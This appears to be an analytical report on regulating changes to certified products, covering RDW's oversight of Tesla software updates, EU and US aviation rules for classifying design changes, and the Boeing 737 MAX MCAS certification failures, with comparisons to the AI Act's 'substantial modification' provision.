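Suppose the approved and retrained versions each fail 10 of 1,000 test runs. Both failure rates are 1%, but with so few failures the true rate of the new version could easily be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.8%. The two versions may also fail in different situations. If the old one braked too late for lorries and the new one brakes too late for cyclists, the unchanged failure rate hides a serious deterioration. A better method, called regression testing, is to run both versions on the same recorded or simulated scenes and examine every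 scene in which the old version succeeded and the new one fails. This is inexpensive, but a recording cannot show how other road users would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

Serious accidents are too rare for tests of this size to measure their rate. RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available, without any relevant incidents. When an event has not occurred in n kilometres, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The true rate here could therefore be as high as one relevant incident every eight million kilometres. The record is very weak evidence about deaths. At about five deaths per billion kilometres, roughly the Dutch average, the expected number over this distance is 0.12. Even a system three times as deadly would most likely have caused none.

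But data accumulate much faster from cars in service than from test cars. The Dutch fleet drove its 24 million kilometres in about ten weeks, so it covered the equivalent of Tesla's 1.8 million test kilometres about every five days. This is a good argument for releasing a retrained version gradually and watching the results. However, if Tesla gave the new version to only 5% of the cars, they would need more than three months to drive 1.8 million kilometres. A company that retrains its network every few weeks would have replaced the version before it finished the comparison.

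### Is RDW's oversight strong enough?

RDW's defenders can point out that it tested the system itself before customers could use it and gets monthly reports. It can investigate further or impose measures if the data look worrying. At the end of November, RDW said it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). Other governments have also had influence, as the lower speed margin shows. Repeating an 18-month assessment for each update would leave drivers with outdated software, including software with known faults.

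In June 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW its own published safety statistics, and that ten of the eleven traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised them. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* that the Dutch infrastructure minister nevertheless refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW denied that Tesla had provided misleading data and stressed that it had not relied solely on the manufacturer, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

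Outsiders cannot easily settle this dispute because most of the evidence is confidential. Popa reports that Tesla asked to keep the European safety file sealed, and RDW confirms that it cannot always disclose what manufacturers regard as commercially sensitive. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) reports that internal emails show Tesla put RDW under pressure during the assessment. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (ETSC, 2026) objects that a committee meeting behind closed doors could extend a single national approval to the whole EU.

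RDW's answer is fairly convincing for the original approval, since its own 1,000 test runs are a substantial check on Tesla's figures, but it is less convincing for later versions. RDW cannot spend 3,000 hours on every retrained network, so the more often Tesla retrains, the more RDW has to rely on Tesla's simulations, fleet data and judgment about which updates matter. RDW could reduce this dependence by keeping a set of test scenarios that Tesla has never seen, running each retrained version through them and publishing the results beside those of the version it approved in April. This would catch at least the larger deteriorations before the software reached 40,000 cars, without revealing Tesla's trade secrets.

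## Aircraft design changes: minor, major, significant and substantial

Aviation authorities, like RDW, cannot repeat a full assessment each time a manufacturer alters a product, so they sort changes into classes. The class determines how much the manufacturer must prove and which version of the safety standards applies. A change that has an appreciable effect on the aircraft is major, and any other change is minor. If a major change is also "significant", the parts it affects must in principle meet the latest standards. If a change is "substantial", the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

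Readers of the AI Act can easily be misled by the word "substantial", which has a different meaning in aviation. There it is the highest category of design change, such as going from four engines to two. A "substantial modification" under the AI Act can be far smaller, because an unplanned effect on compliance is enough. An aircraft change comparable to such a modification would usually be classed as major, and the manufacturer would keep its type certificate.

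| Class of change | Test | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on airworthiness or environmental characteristics | The change and the areas it affects meet the existing certification basis |
| Major but not significant | An appreciable effect, but the configuration, construction and certification assumptions still hold | The change and the areas it affects normally meet the existing certification basis |
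| Significant | The configuration, construction or certification assumptions no longer hold | The change and the areas it affects meet the latest standards, with some exceptions |
| Substantial | The change requires an almost complete new investigation | The whole aircraft meets the latest standards |

### Minor or major

Point 21.A.91 of the EU rules defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on the aircraft's mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics, operational suitability data (which cover pilot training, for example), environmental characteristics, or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Every other change is major. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses almost the same test in 14 CFR 21.93, but it separately classifies changes that may increase noise or emissions.

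Because changes are major by default, a manufacturer that does not know whether a change has an appreciable effect has no good reason to call it minor. The AI Act has the opposite default. It defines "substantial modification", and the existing assessment remains valid after any change outside that definition.

"Appreciable" is about as vague as the AI Act's "affected", so EASA adds more specific conditions in its guidance. A change should count as major if one or more of the following apply:

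- It requires an adjustment of the certification basis, such as a special condition for an unusual feature.
- The manufacturer relies on a new interpretation of the standards that the agency has neither published nor agreed to.
- The manufacturer shows compliance by methods that the agency has not previously accepted for this kind of change.
- The manufacturer needs a considerable amount of new evidence and has to re-evaluate the old evidence to a considerable degree.
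- It alters the airworthiness limitations or operating limitations.
- An airworthiness directive, which is a mandatory safety order, requires it.
- It introduces or affects functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

Several of these conditions concern the evidence rather than the aircraft. A change can be major because it is hard to assess, even if the aircraft turns out to fly exactly as before. If the provider of the hiring software had to invent a bias test to evaluate a retrained model, an aviation authority would treat that as a reason to look more closely.

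Because of the condition on airworthiness directives, even the correction of a safety defect normally goes through the fuller procedure. The agency can agree to treat a simple correction as minor because it is already involved in the case. More generally, a manufacturer can ask for a lower classification when a strict application of the conditions would make a change major, and the agency can then take responsibility for the lower classification. Manufacturers should also consult the agency when in doubt and record the reasons for each classification.

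The guidance treats improvements differently depending on what the change affects. Most of its safety examples mention only adverse effects, such as those on metal fatigue or handling. A lower certified noise level can make a change major if the manufacturer wants credit for it, and a decrease in engine emissions can matter as much as an increase. The noise rule makes sense because a manufacturer that wants to rely on an improvement should have to prove it. The same reasoning would apply to a provider that advertises its retrained hiring software as more accurate.

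### Software levels and the exception for parameters

For software, much depends on what would happen if it failed. The aviation industry uses five software levels, which come from a standard known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe:

- Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, normally with the loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths.
- Level B is for hazardous failures, which greatly reduce safety margins or seriously or fatally injure a small number of people on board.
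- Level C is for major failures, which significantly reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload.
- Level D is for minor failures, which reduce safety only slightly.
- Level E is for failures that have no effect on safety.

Here, "major" and "minor" describe the severity of a failure, whereas in point 21.A.91 they describe the size of a change. The level determines how thoroughly the developer must verify the software. At Level A, for example, the developer must test that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

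In Appendix A to its guidance on point 21.A.91, EASA gives criteria for changes to software whose failure would be catastrophic, hazardous or major. Such a change should count as major in three cases:

- The executable code of Level A or Level B software changes, unless the developer merely gives a parameter a new value and had already verified the range containing that value for the last certified version.
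- The software moves up to, or down from, Level A, B or C.
- The executable code of Level C software changes deeply, for example because the developer re-engineers it for a new processor.

Britain has kept the same wording since leaving the EU, in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline*.

For Levels A and B, the amount of changed code doesn't matter, so correcting a single line can be enough to make a change major. This is strict but understandable, because a small edit can affect other parts of the program and the developer tested one particular version of the code.

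The exception for parameters works because the existing evidence covers the new value. Suppose a Level A program limits rudder movement to 20 degrees per second, and the manufacturer has verified the software for every limit between 15 and 25. The manufacturer can change the limit to 22 under the exception, but not to 27. It also cannot use the exception to replace the fixed limit with a formula based on airspeed, even if the formula always gives a result between 15 and 25, because the formula is new code. The exception requires a parameter whose range can be tested, which is much easier for one rudder limit than for millions of model weights.

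The exception removes only one reason for calling a change major. EASA separately lists changes to flight-control functions that make an aircraft harder to handle, including adjustments to how strongly the controls respond. Changes to systems whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic should also count as major. A manufacturer that stays within the verified range must therefore still consider the effect on the whole aircraft. Security can also matter, for instance if new software creates a data link between the systems that control the aircraft and the airline's information network.

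### Significant changes and the latest standards

Manufacturers often prefer modifying an old aircraft to designing a new one, and old aircraft were certified against old standards. The US Department of Transportation gave this as the reason for the American rule on changed products, noting that fewer products were completely new designs and more were approved designs with multiple changes.

Under point 21.A.101, a major change and the areas it affects must comply with the standards in force on the date of the application. For large aeroplanes an application is valid for five years, so a manufacturer cannot secure today's standards indefinitely by applying early. If the change is not significant, the manufacturer may use earlier standards, though none older than those in the existing certification basis. A change is automatically significant if it meets either of two criteria:

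- The aircraft does not retain its general configuration or its principles of construction.
- The assumptions used for certifying the aircraft do not remain valid.

A longer fuselage changes the general configuration. Building the primary structure from composite material instead of metal changes the principles of construction. Reducing the number of pilots or allowing flight in icing conditions invalidates the original assumptions. The agency assesses these changes at the level of the whole aircraft, so making a single component in an unusual way is not a significant change.

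EASA and the American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities agreed on long tables of examples to make decisions more predictable. Some examples set numerical thresholds, so an increase of more than 10% in a large aeroplane's design weight, maximum thrust or cabin pressure is significant. Others are informed judgements. A cockpit touchscreen typically leaves the original assumptions valid, but voice-activated controls would probably invalidate them.

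The table for turbine engines lists "software changes" as not significant, so a change to the Level A code that controls an engine can be major without being significant. The manufacturer has to show that the new software complies, but it may use the standards that applied to the old software.

The criterion about assumptions is the hardest to apply. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), an advisory committee made up mainly of industry representatives found the current American definition difficult to apply consistently outside the listed examples. It also found that some people see the definition as a "wild card" for classifying changes as significant. The committee would define the assumptions as the operating conditions, configurations, system architectures, behaviours, environments and intended uses under which the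 manufacturer shows compliance. These assumptions would become invalid when a change creates or alters hazards so much that the manufacturer can no longer use its original approach to compliance.

This July 2026 proposal, which is not law, would make the criterion more concrete by requiring the manufacturer to write down its assumptions and check whether its methods still work. For the hiring software, one such assumption might be that a recruiter reads every application the software ranks near the bottom.

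### What has to meet the new standards

Even a significant change does not bring the whole aircraft up to date. There are three exceptions:

- Areas that the change does not affect keep their existing certification basis.
- The manufacturer may use an earlier standard if the latest one would not contribute materially to safety.
- It may also do so if meeting the latest standard would be impractical, meaning that the cost would be out of proportion to the safety benefit.

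A design change can affect areas of an aircraft that are not themselves modified. When a manufacturer adds winglets, the upturned tips that reduce drag, the central structure of the wing has to carry greater loads. EASA therefore treats that structure as affected even if it is strong enough to need no modification. But a new fitting for a passenger seat may affect the seat's strength and not the flammability of its fabric, so the old fire tests remain valid.

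A retrained model is harder to divide up this way, since its weights do not separate neatly by function.

One example in the guidance shows how the agency judges practicality. A manufacturer lengthens an aircraft by 6.1 metres and gives it new landing gear, which throws debris at a different part of the wing. The manufacturer wants to keep the old fuel tank covers, although a later standard requires covers that resist impact and fire. Large jets had suffered two accidents of the kind the later standard aims to prevent in 200 million departures. The manufacturer expects to build more than 2,000 aircraft that each make five flights a day, or about 3.65 million flights a year. At the historical rate, that would mean one accident roughly every 27 years. The agency requires the better covers even at that rate, because they would cost very little.

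A manufacturer may support its case with service experience, since it makes little sense to redesign a well-understood part with a good record. It cannot argue that it is a small company or that updating its paperwork would be expensive. Even for a change that is not significant, if the old standards do not cover a new feature, the agency applies a later standard or, where none exists, writes special conditions. For example, it requires lightning protection for a new flight-critical electronic display even if the aircraft's original standards did not cover it.

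### When a new type certificate is necessary

Point 21.A.19 of the EU rules and section 21.19 of the US rules require a manufacturer to apply for a new type certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it requires a "substantially complete investigation" of compliance. EASA explains that this happens when most of the existing evidence does not apply to the changed aircraft. The manufacturer then can't argue that the changed aircraft complies because it resembles the old one.

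For large aeroplanes, the guidance lists five examples:

- a change in the number or location of the engines;
- a move from a high wing to a low wing;
- a change from an all-metal to an all-composite aircraft;
- a different tail configuration;
- an increase from subsonic to supersonic flight.

If a design change is substantial, the manufacturer has to meet all the latest standards, although it may reuse old data that are still valid. In practice it considers whether the change is substantial before asking whether it is significant, because a substantial change requires a new certificate rather than an amendment to the existing one.

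The threshold is less clear than the examples suggest. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), the same advisory committee called the American examples inadequate and incomplete. It reported that they had led to inconsistent decisions and that applicants sometimes failed to consider the question. Manufacturers that redesign an aircraft's basic layout usually apply for a new certificate without being told to, but old designs that change gradually are harder to classify.

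The committee's review of past projects found that one business jet, the Cessna 560XL, had gained up to 87% in weight and thrust compared with the aircraft first certified, and its fuselage and wingspan had grown by about 20%. Airbus's single-aisle aircraft had gained about 30% in weight and thrust. None of these changes led to a substantially complete investigation.

The committee concluded that no single percentage would work for all aircraft. For large aeroplanes, it proposed that a change, or an accumulation of changes, should be substantial if it affects at least three of five characteristics:

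1. The main physical configuration or overall construction changes, for example from metal to composite.
2. The airframe changes beyond set limits, such as 40% in fuselage length or 30% in wing area.
3. Changes across critical systems extensively affect either the aircraft's overall architecture or the way the crew interacts with it.
4. The engines use a different principle of propulsion or operation.
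5. Thrust or maximum take-off weight changes by more than 45%.

This is probably a better measure than thrust alone, because much of the old evidence can remain valid when a manufacturer fits more powerful engines. But it gives little weight to software. A manufacturer could replace all the flight computers, displays and control programs in an old airframe and meet only the third criterion. The FAA committee accepted this result because it thought a change to systems alone would not typically require a new investigation of the whole aircraft.

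In its 2026 addendum, the committee also proposed that a change be considered substantial only if the manufacturer had to re-establish "nearly all" of the compliance data and could reuse at most a minimal amount. The current guidance requires only that "most" of the evidence no longer applies. Read literally, the proposal would make new certificates rarer, which suits manufacturers.

### Small changes that add up

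The manufacturer compares each change with a baseline product, a specific approved configuration with its own certification basis. The model name does not matter, because the manufacturer chooses it for commercial reasons. As EASA points out, vastly different aircraft can have the same model name. Very different AI systems could also share a name, which matters for the AI Act's grace period for systems of the same "type and model".

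The rules require manufacturers to add up earlier changes whose effects accumulate, such as increases in weight, thrust or fuselage length, so that they can't avoid the thresholds by taking small steps. In EASA's example, a manufacturer that proposes to increase an aircraft's weight by 5%, after earlier increases of 4% and 3%, has to treat the proposal as an increase of about 12%. That exceeds the 10% threshold for a large aeroplane, so the latest increase is significant even though each increase was below the threshold by itself.

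The count includes only changes made since the manufacturer last upgraded the certification basis for the affected area, so it does not always go back to the first aircraft of the type. If the manufacturer had complied with the latest standards when it made the second increase, it would now have to count only the third.

The AI Act leaves open which baseline a change should be measured against, and the aircraft rule gives a sensible answer. Small changes accumulate until the manufacturer has shown that the resulting design meets newer requirements. Under the same rule, the half-point accuracy losses from each retraining of the hiring software would add up until the provider had carried out a new assessment.

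Manufacturers also cannot divide one large project into several small applications. If a manufacturer plans a series of changes, it should tell the agency when it first applies, and the agency will classify the series as a whole.

The method works best for quantities. Three weight increases are easy to add up, but it is much harder to add up the combined effect of a new cockpit display, a revised alarm and a software function that moves the tail. Each change may be harmless alone but cause trouble in combination with the others. An engineer has to work out how they interact, and the rule on accumulation does little to help.

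For substantial changes, there is no agreement on which aircraft to compare the changed one with. The FAA committee described American guidance on this as "silent, confusing, or conflicting". A working group of aviation authorities proposed a fixed "reference type design". The committee did not generally favour this in 2024, because it feared that manufacturers would then avoid improvements that required a complete investigation.

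By July 2026 the FAA committee had worked out a compromise. The reference would be a configuration that complies as a whole with a single version of the standards. A manufacturer could establish a new reference by bringing the entire aircraft up to a later version, and would then measure further changes against it. This would give manufacturers a reason to reassess the whole aircraft voluntarily and periodically. AI providers under internal control have no comparable incentive, since their assessments do not expire.

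### Who classifies and who approves

In the EU, a company can obtain approval as a design organisation, for which the agency examines its procedures and then monitors it. Within the terms of its approval, the organisation may classify changes as minor or major and approve minor changes itself, under point 21.A.263(c). It may also approve certain major changes. It must document its decisions in as much detail as if the agency were making them, keep the records and hand them over on request.

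Larger changes normally go to the agency, which does not check every calculation. The applicant for a major change divides the compliance work into groups and assesses, for each group, how likely it is that a failure to comply has gone unnoticed and how serious the consequences could be. This assessment is based on novelty, complexity, criticality, and the applicant's experience and past performance. The applicant then proposes which parts the agency should verify. The agency would therefore examine a new method for testing flight controls more closely than a familiar type of galley.

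The agency has the final say on whether a change is significant or substantial. This is an important safeguard because those decisions can save a manufacturer the most money. The weak point is the first classification, as minor or major. If a design organisation wrongly classifies a change as minor and approves it, the agency may not learn of the mistake until it inspects the records, much as an authority may not learn of a carmaker's mistake until it audits the company under UN Regulation 156.

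American law is broadly similar. Under section 21.95, manufacturers may approve minor changes before submitting any data, if they use a method the FAA accepts. For a major change, section 21.97 requires the applicant to provide the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply, and certify that it has met the requirements.

Companies other than the manufacturer need a supplemental type certificate to make a major change to an aircraft. This certificate covers their modification and leaves the original certificate with the manufacturer. The AI Act has no equivalent, so the supermarket whose fine-tuning is a substantial modification becomes responsible for the entire system. A supplemental approval would divide responsibility more fairly, although the supermarket would still have to identify everything its fine-tuning affected.

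### Three changes to an airliner

Suppose an airline wants to replace a magazine rack in the cabin with a slightly lighter one. The new rack is far from any exit, and its material has passed the fire tests. The change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft, so an approved design organisation can classify it as minor and approve it. The organisation must still show that the rack meets the applicable standards, for example that it will not come loose in an emergency landing.

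If an airline adds a galley that narrows the route to an exit, the design organisation must reassess whether passengers can evacuate in time, and the change is major but not significant. EASA classifies even a completely new interior as not significant if the fuselage length stays the same. An increase in the maximum number of passengers is significant, because the earlier evacuation evidence covers only the lower number.

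Next, the manufacturer wants the aircraft to respond more gently to the stick at low speed. The Level A flight-control software multiplies the stick's movement by a factor, which the manufacturer lowers from 1.0 to 0.9. If the manufacturer has already verified the software for factors between 0.8 and 1.2, the criterion for changed code does not make the change major. But the change is still major because it is meant to alter how the aircraft handles, and so has an appreciable effect on operational characteristics.

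The manufacturer therefore has to show that the aircraft still handles safely, probably with simulator and flight tests. The change is unlikely to be significant, because the aircraft keeps its configuration and the original assumptions still hold. Replacing mechanical controls with a fully electronic "fly-by-wire" system would normally be significant, because it requires a complete reassessment of handling, performance and the crew's workload. For aircraft that are already partly fly-by-wire, the step to a full system may not be significant.

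Finally, the manufacturer wants a more efficient engine. A new type of engine is normally a major change, but not a significant one if it sits in the same position, works on the same principle and provides less than 10% more thrust. A much wider engine can make the change significant even if thrust stays the same, because its housing affects the airflow and handling of the whole aircraft. The wing and its engine mountings must then meet the latest standards, while the cabin seats can keep their old certification basis if the change does not affect them. Moving the engines from the wings to the rear fuselage requires a new type certificate.

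The FAA committee works through a similar case, in which a manufacturer fits a heavier engine with a larger fan. The engine changes the aircraft's flight characteristics and the loads on its structure, and it needs a new attachment to the wing. The manufacturer applies in February 2023 and plans to finish in December 2027. When the project slips to December 2029, the reference date for the standards moves to February 2025, and several newer requirements apply to the affected areas. Throughout, the manufacturer is amending its existing certificate, as Boeing did to get the 737 MAX approved.

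## The Boeing 737 MAX: a new model approved as a change to an old design

The FAA issued the Boeing 737's type certificate in 1967. On 8 March 2017 it amended that certificate to cover the 737-8, the first model of the 737 MAX family. The 737-8 was the twelfth derivative of the original aircraft, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), preliminary findings from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Investigators found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules when they treated the MAX as a change to the 737. But the process had not led anyone to assess the new flight-control software as part of the whole aircraft.

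### Standards from several decades

The most detailed account of the approval is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the FAA commissioned after the second accident. The reviewers came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and none of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX.

Compared with its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG), the MAX had new engines, a modified structure to carry them, new winglets, a reshaped rear fuselage, electronically controlled spoilers and additional flight-control software. FAA staff had no doubt that these changes were not extensive enough to require a new type certificate.

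Boeing applied for the amendment in June 2012. Because of the exceptions for changed products, the MAX had to meet requirements dating from 1967, 2012 and the years between. Boeing also chose to meet some standards that took effect after its application. The FAA's data sheet for the aircraft lists exceptions to about 40 regulations.

Crew alerting, the lights, messages and sounds that tell pilots about faults, is one example. Section 25.1322 of the US rules governs it. The latest version at the time ranked alerts by urgency, required warnings and cautions to reach at least two of the pilot's senses, and required a design that minimised the effects of false alerts. The MAX kept an alerting system that did not meet all of these requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's list of the paragraphs it did meet covers matters such as clarity, priority and colour, but omits the paragraph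 on false alerts. The reviewers needed considerable background knowledge to work this out, because the data sheet did not clearly state which version applied.

Boeing justified such exceptions mainly by the similarity between the MAX and the NG. It argued that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots, and that differences between the cockpits might confuse them. This concern is reasonable for an airline that flies both models, but Air Canada bought the MAX without having bought any earlier 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX.

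### MCAS and its revision

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. The handling problem arose at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. When a sensor indicated a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

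Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests it found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when approaching a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover that case. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, because the air exerts less force on it. According to figures widely published after the accidents, the maximum movement per activation rose from 0.6 degrees in the original design to 2.5 degrees in the extended one.

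The reviewers traced this change through successive versions of the software requirements. Revision C contained a table of values for high speeds only, and Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing's safety assessment went only as far as Revision C because the company considered high-speed operation the critical case. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

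The larger movement made the aircraft much more dependent on the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would recognise a fault within one second and react within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, MCAS would have stopped by itself after just over two seconds, but the 2.5-degree limit allowed it to continue for more than nine.

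There was little evidence for the four-second response time. The figures came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the reviewers found no studies that supported these figures. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer even when they expected the event. Boeing also assumed that the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each false activation, and therefore that several activations would be no worse than one.

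MCAS also relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time and did not compare its reading with that of the aircraft's other sensor. Boeing's analysis of sensor failures already covered the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had rated this combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. It therefore never examined what a single false reading, which was much more likely, would now do to the aircraft.

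A further assumption made the failure look rarer. Boeing classed a false activation as hazardous, so its probability could not exceed about one in ten million per flight hour. To meet this limit, the safety assessment multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The failure itself could then occur once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that this is not a standard approach. It makes sense only if a failure is harmless in the rest of the range, and both accidents happened within minutes of an ordinary take-off.

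### The accidents and the investigations

Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Nine days later, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual explaining how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States three days later. Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the two accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, MCAS activated and moved the stabiliser far out of position.

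Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Relying on one sensor had seemed acceptable only because of those assumptions. In December 2022, Ethiopian investigators concluded that the probable cause of the second crash was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by false sensor data.

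The House committee's final report, published in September 2020, looked more broadly at Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the report's five themes as production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation and Boeing's influence over FAA oversight. None of these is specifically about whether to amend a certificate or issue a new one, although the report also discusses the changed product rule and the exceptions for crew alerting.

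As far as the handling of changes is concerned, the investigations point to three separate failures, which call for different remedies.

### Changes assessed one at a time

The FAA had tightened its rule on changed products in 2000, partly to deal with accumulating changes, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the resulting process worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems interact or how pilots use those systems.

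The reviewers understood the rule to mean that a manufacturer should treat the whole aircraft as affected until it shows otherwise. Boeing instead started from the individual changes and presented each one separately, with the areas it affected. It did several failure analyses for individual subsystems but did not combine them for the whole aircraft.

This approach can miss unchanged parts that affect a change, such as the angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing had not changed the sensor since the NG, and MCAS did not affect how it worked, so it fell outside "the change and areas affected by the change", the phrase that sets the scope of the assessment. Boeing kept its earlier assumptions about how pilots would respond to false readings from the sensor, although a false reading could now cause MCAS to move the stabiliser while the crew was dealing with several alerts. The reviewers recommended extending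 the assessment to areas that affect a change.

This would be a useful addition for AI systems too. Suppose the hiring software relies on a separate program that extracts employment dates from CVs and occasionally misreads them. The old model gave little weight to gaps in employment, but the retrained one gives them a lot. The same extraction errors now push good candidates down the ranking, even though the provider has not changed the extraction program.

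### New values treated as already assessed

Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds largely by adding entries to a table that the software already used. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new or novel, partly because a military tanker was already flying with a version of it. But the analysis they relied on covered only the high-speed values.

EASA's exception for parameters covers changes to certified software only if the new values stay within an already verified range. Boeing revised MCAS before certification, but the same principle would have required it to analyse the low-speed values, because they lay outside the range it had assessed.

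The changed product rule could not fill this gap, because it compares the MAX with the NG, not successive drafts of the MAX with each other. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended feedback steps during certification so that engineers would return to the safety assessment when the design changed. An AI provider can make the same mistake by completing its conformity assessment on a candidate model and then adjusting the weights until launch. The assessment then no longer describes the product, even though a change before launch does not count as a substantial modification.

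### Delegation without full disclosure

Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to the manufacturer's employees, and that Congress has encouraged it to do so. For the MAX, the FAA initially delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing's authorised unit, and delegated more as the project went on. It at first kept the MCAS safety documents for itself but later handed these over too. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers.

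The reviewers thought delegation could work if the authority knew enough about the design to intervene, but the FAA did not know enough about MCAS. Boeing had spread the description of the function over many documents, often revised versions of NG documents. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not mention the low-speed extension. Information on MCAS was removed from the draft pilots' manual during certification, so the FAA board responsible for training requirements was not fully aware of the function either. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions on the FAA's behalf.

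Fuller disclosure would probably have made a difference. MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the control column felt to the pilot. With hindsight, the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that the FAA would likely have required a formal paper on this use had it known the details. Such a paper would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

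### Would a new type certificate have prevented the accidents?

The best argument for letting manufacturers amend old certificates, as Boeing did with one from 1967, is that an old design has a record. Engineers know which parts wear out and which faults pilots handle badly, while a new design brings unfamiliar faults. Requiring a new certificate for every large improvement might also discourage manufacturers from improving old aircraft. The reviewers credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in an exemplary safety record, with one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

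Congress asked whether there should be a time limit on amending certificates. The research organisation MITRE weighed the costs and benefits for the FAA and advised against it, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). MITRE instead suggested identifying the standards most critical to safety and limiting manufacturers' freedom to negotiate exceptions to them. This seems a better approach, because a certificate's age is only a rough guide to which old standards still matter.

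However, a good service record is relevant only if the part keeps doing the same job. The NG's sensor had a long record as a source of information for pilots and existing systems, but none as the sole trigger for MCAS.

A new certificate would not by itself have exposed the fault in MCAS either. The MAX already had to meet the latest version of the general rule on system safety, section 25.1309. Even with a new certificate, Boeing could have used the same guidance on reaction times, the FAA could have delegated the same documents, and the safety assessment could still have stopped at Revision C.

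Approval as a new design might have helped indirectly, because Boeing would have had to meet the modern alerting standard in full and assess the whole cockpit under section 25.1302, which covers the systems that pilots use. In the actual programme, Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to that section and designed no tests of how pilots would cope with MCAS. A whole-cockpit assessment could have shown that a false sensor reading produced too many alerts for the crew to recognise the stabiliser problem quickly, but only if Boeing had included that failure in the tests.

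### Reforms since 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 117 required the FAA to revise its policy on amended certificates and make sure it evaluates changes from the perspective of the whole aircraft. The FAA also had to consider whether certain features, such as a new flight control system, should rule out an amended certificate. Other provisions require manufacturers to disclose details of systems that alter the flight path without a command from the crew, and to tell the FAA when this information changes.

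The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliner models without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Two more MAX models were still awaiting approval at that deadline. Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the act, but it required safety improvements to the MAX, including another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings.

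The revision of the changed product rule has been slower. In 2022 a working group of six aviation authorities recommended better guidance on cumulative effects and an analysis of how each change could interact with the rest of the aircraft. Most of its members also favoured removing the exception for standards that are impractical to meet, but they wanted public comments first. The FAA committee of industry representatives, whose definitions of "significant" and "substantial" appear in the previous section, would keep the exception and asked the FAA to address the need for public comment when granting one.

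The committee also proposed that later amendments to the safety standards should no longer affect whether a change counts as significant. This would make classification more predictable, but the FAA could not cite newer standards as a reason to treat a change as significant. The working group had warned in August 2025 that one of the committee's earlier definitions could reduce how many changes counted as significant, and the committee then simplified that definition.

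The FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. It also planned to issue new guidance on pilot reaction times by then, along with a procedure for telling its engineers when a manufacturer changes a safety assessment. But the committee was still recommending changes to the rule in July 2026. In May 2026, the FAA's website listed *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the guidance that the reviewers had criticised, as active. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* shows no proposal on changed products between early July and mid-September.

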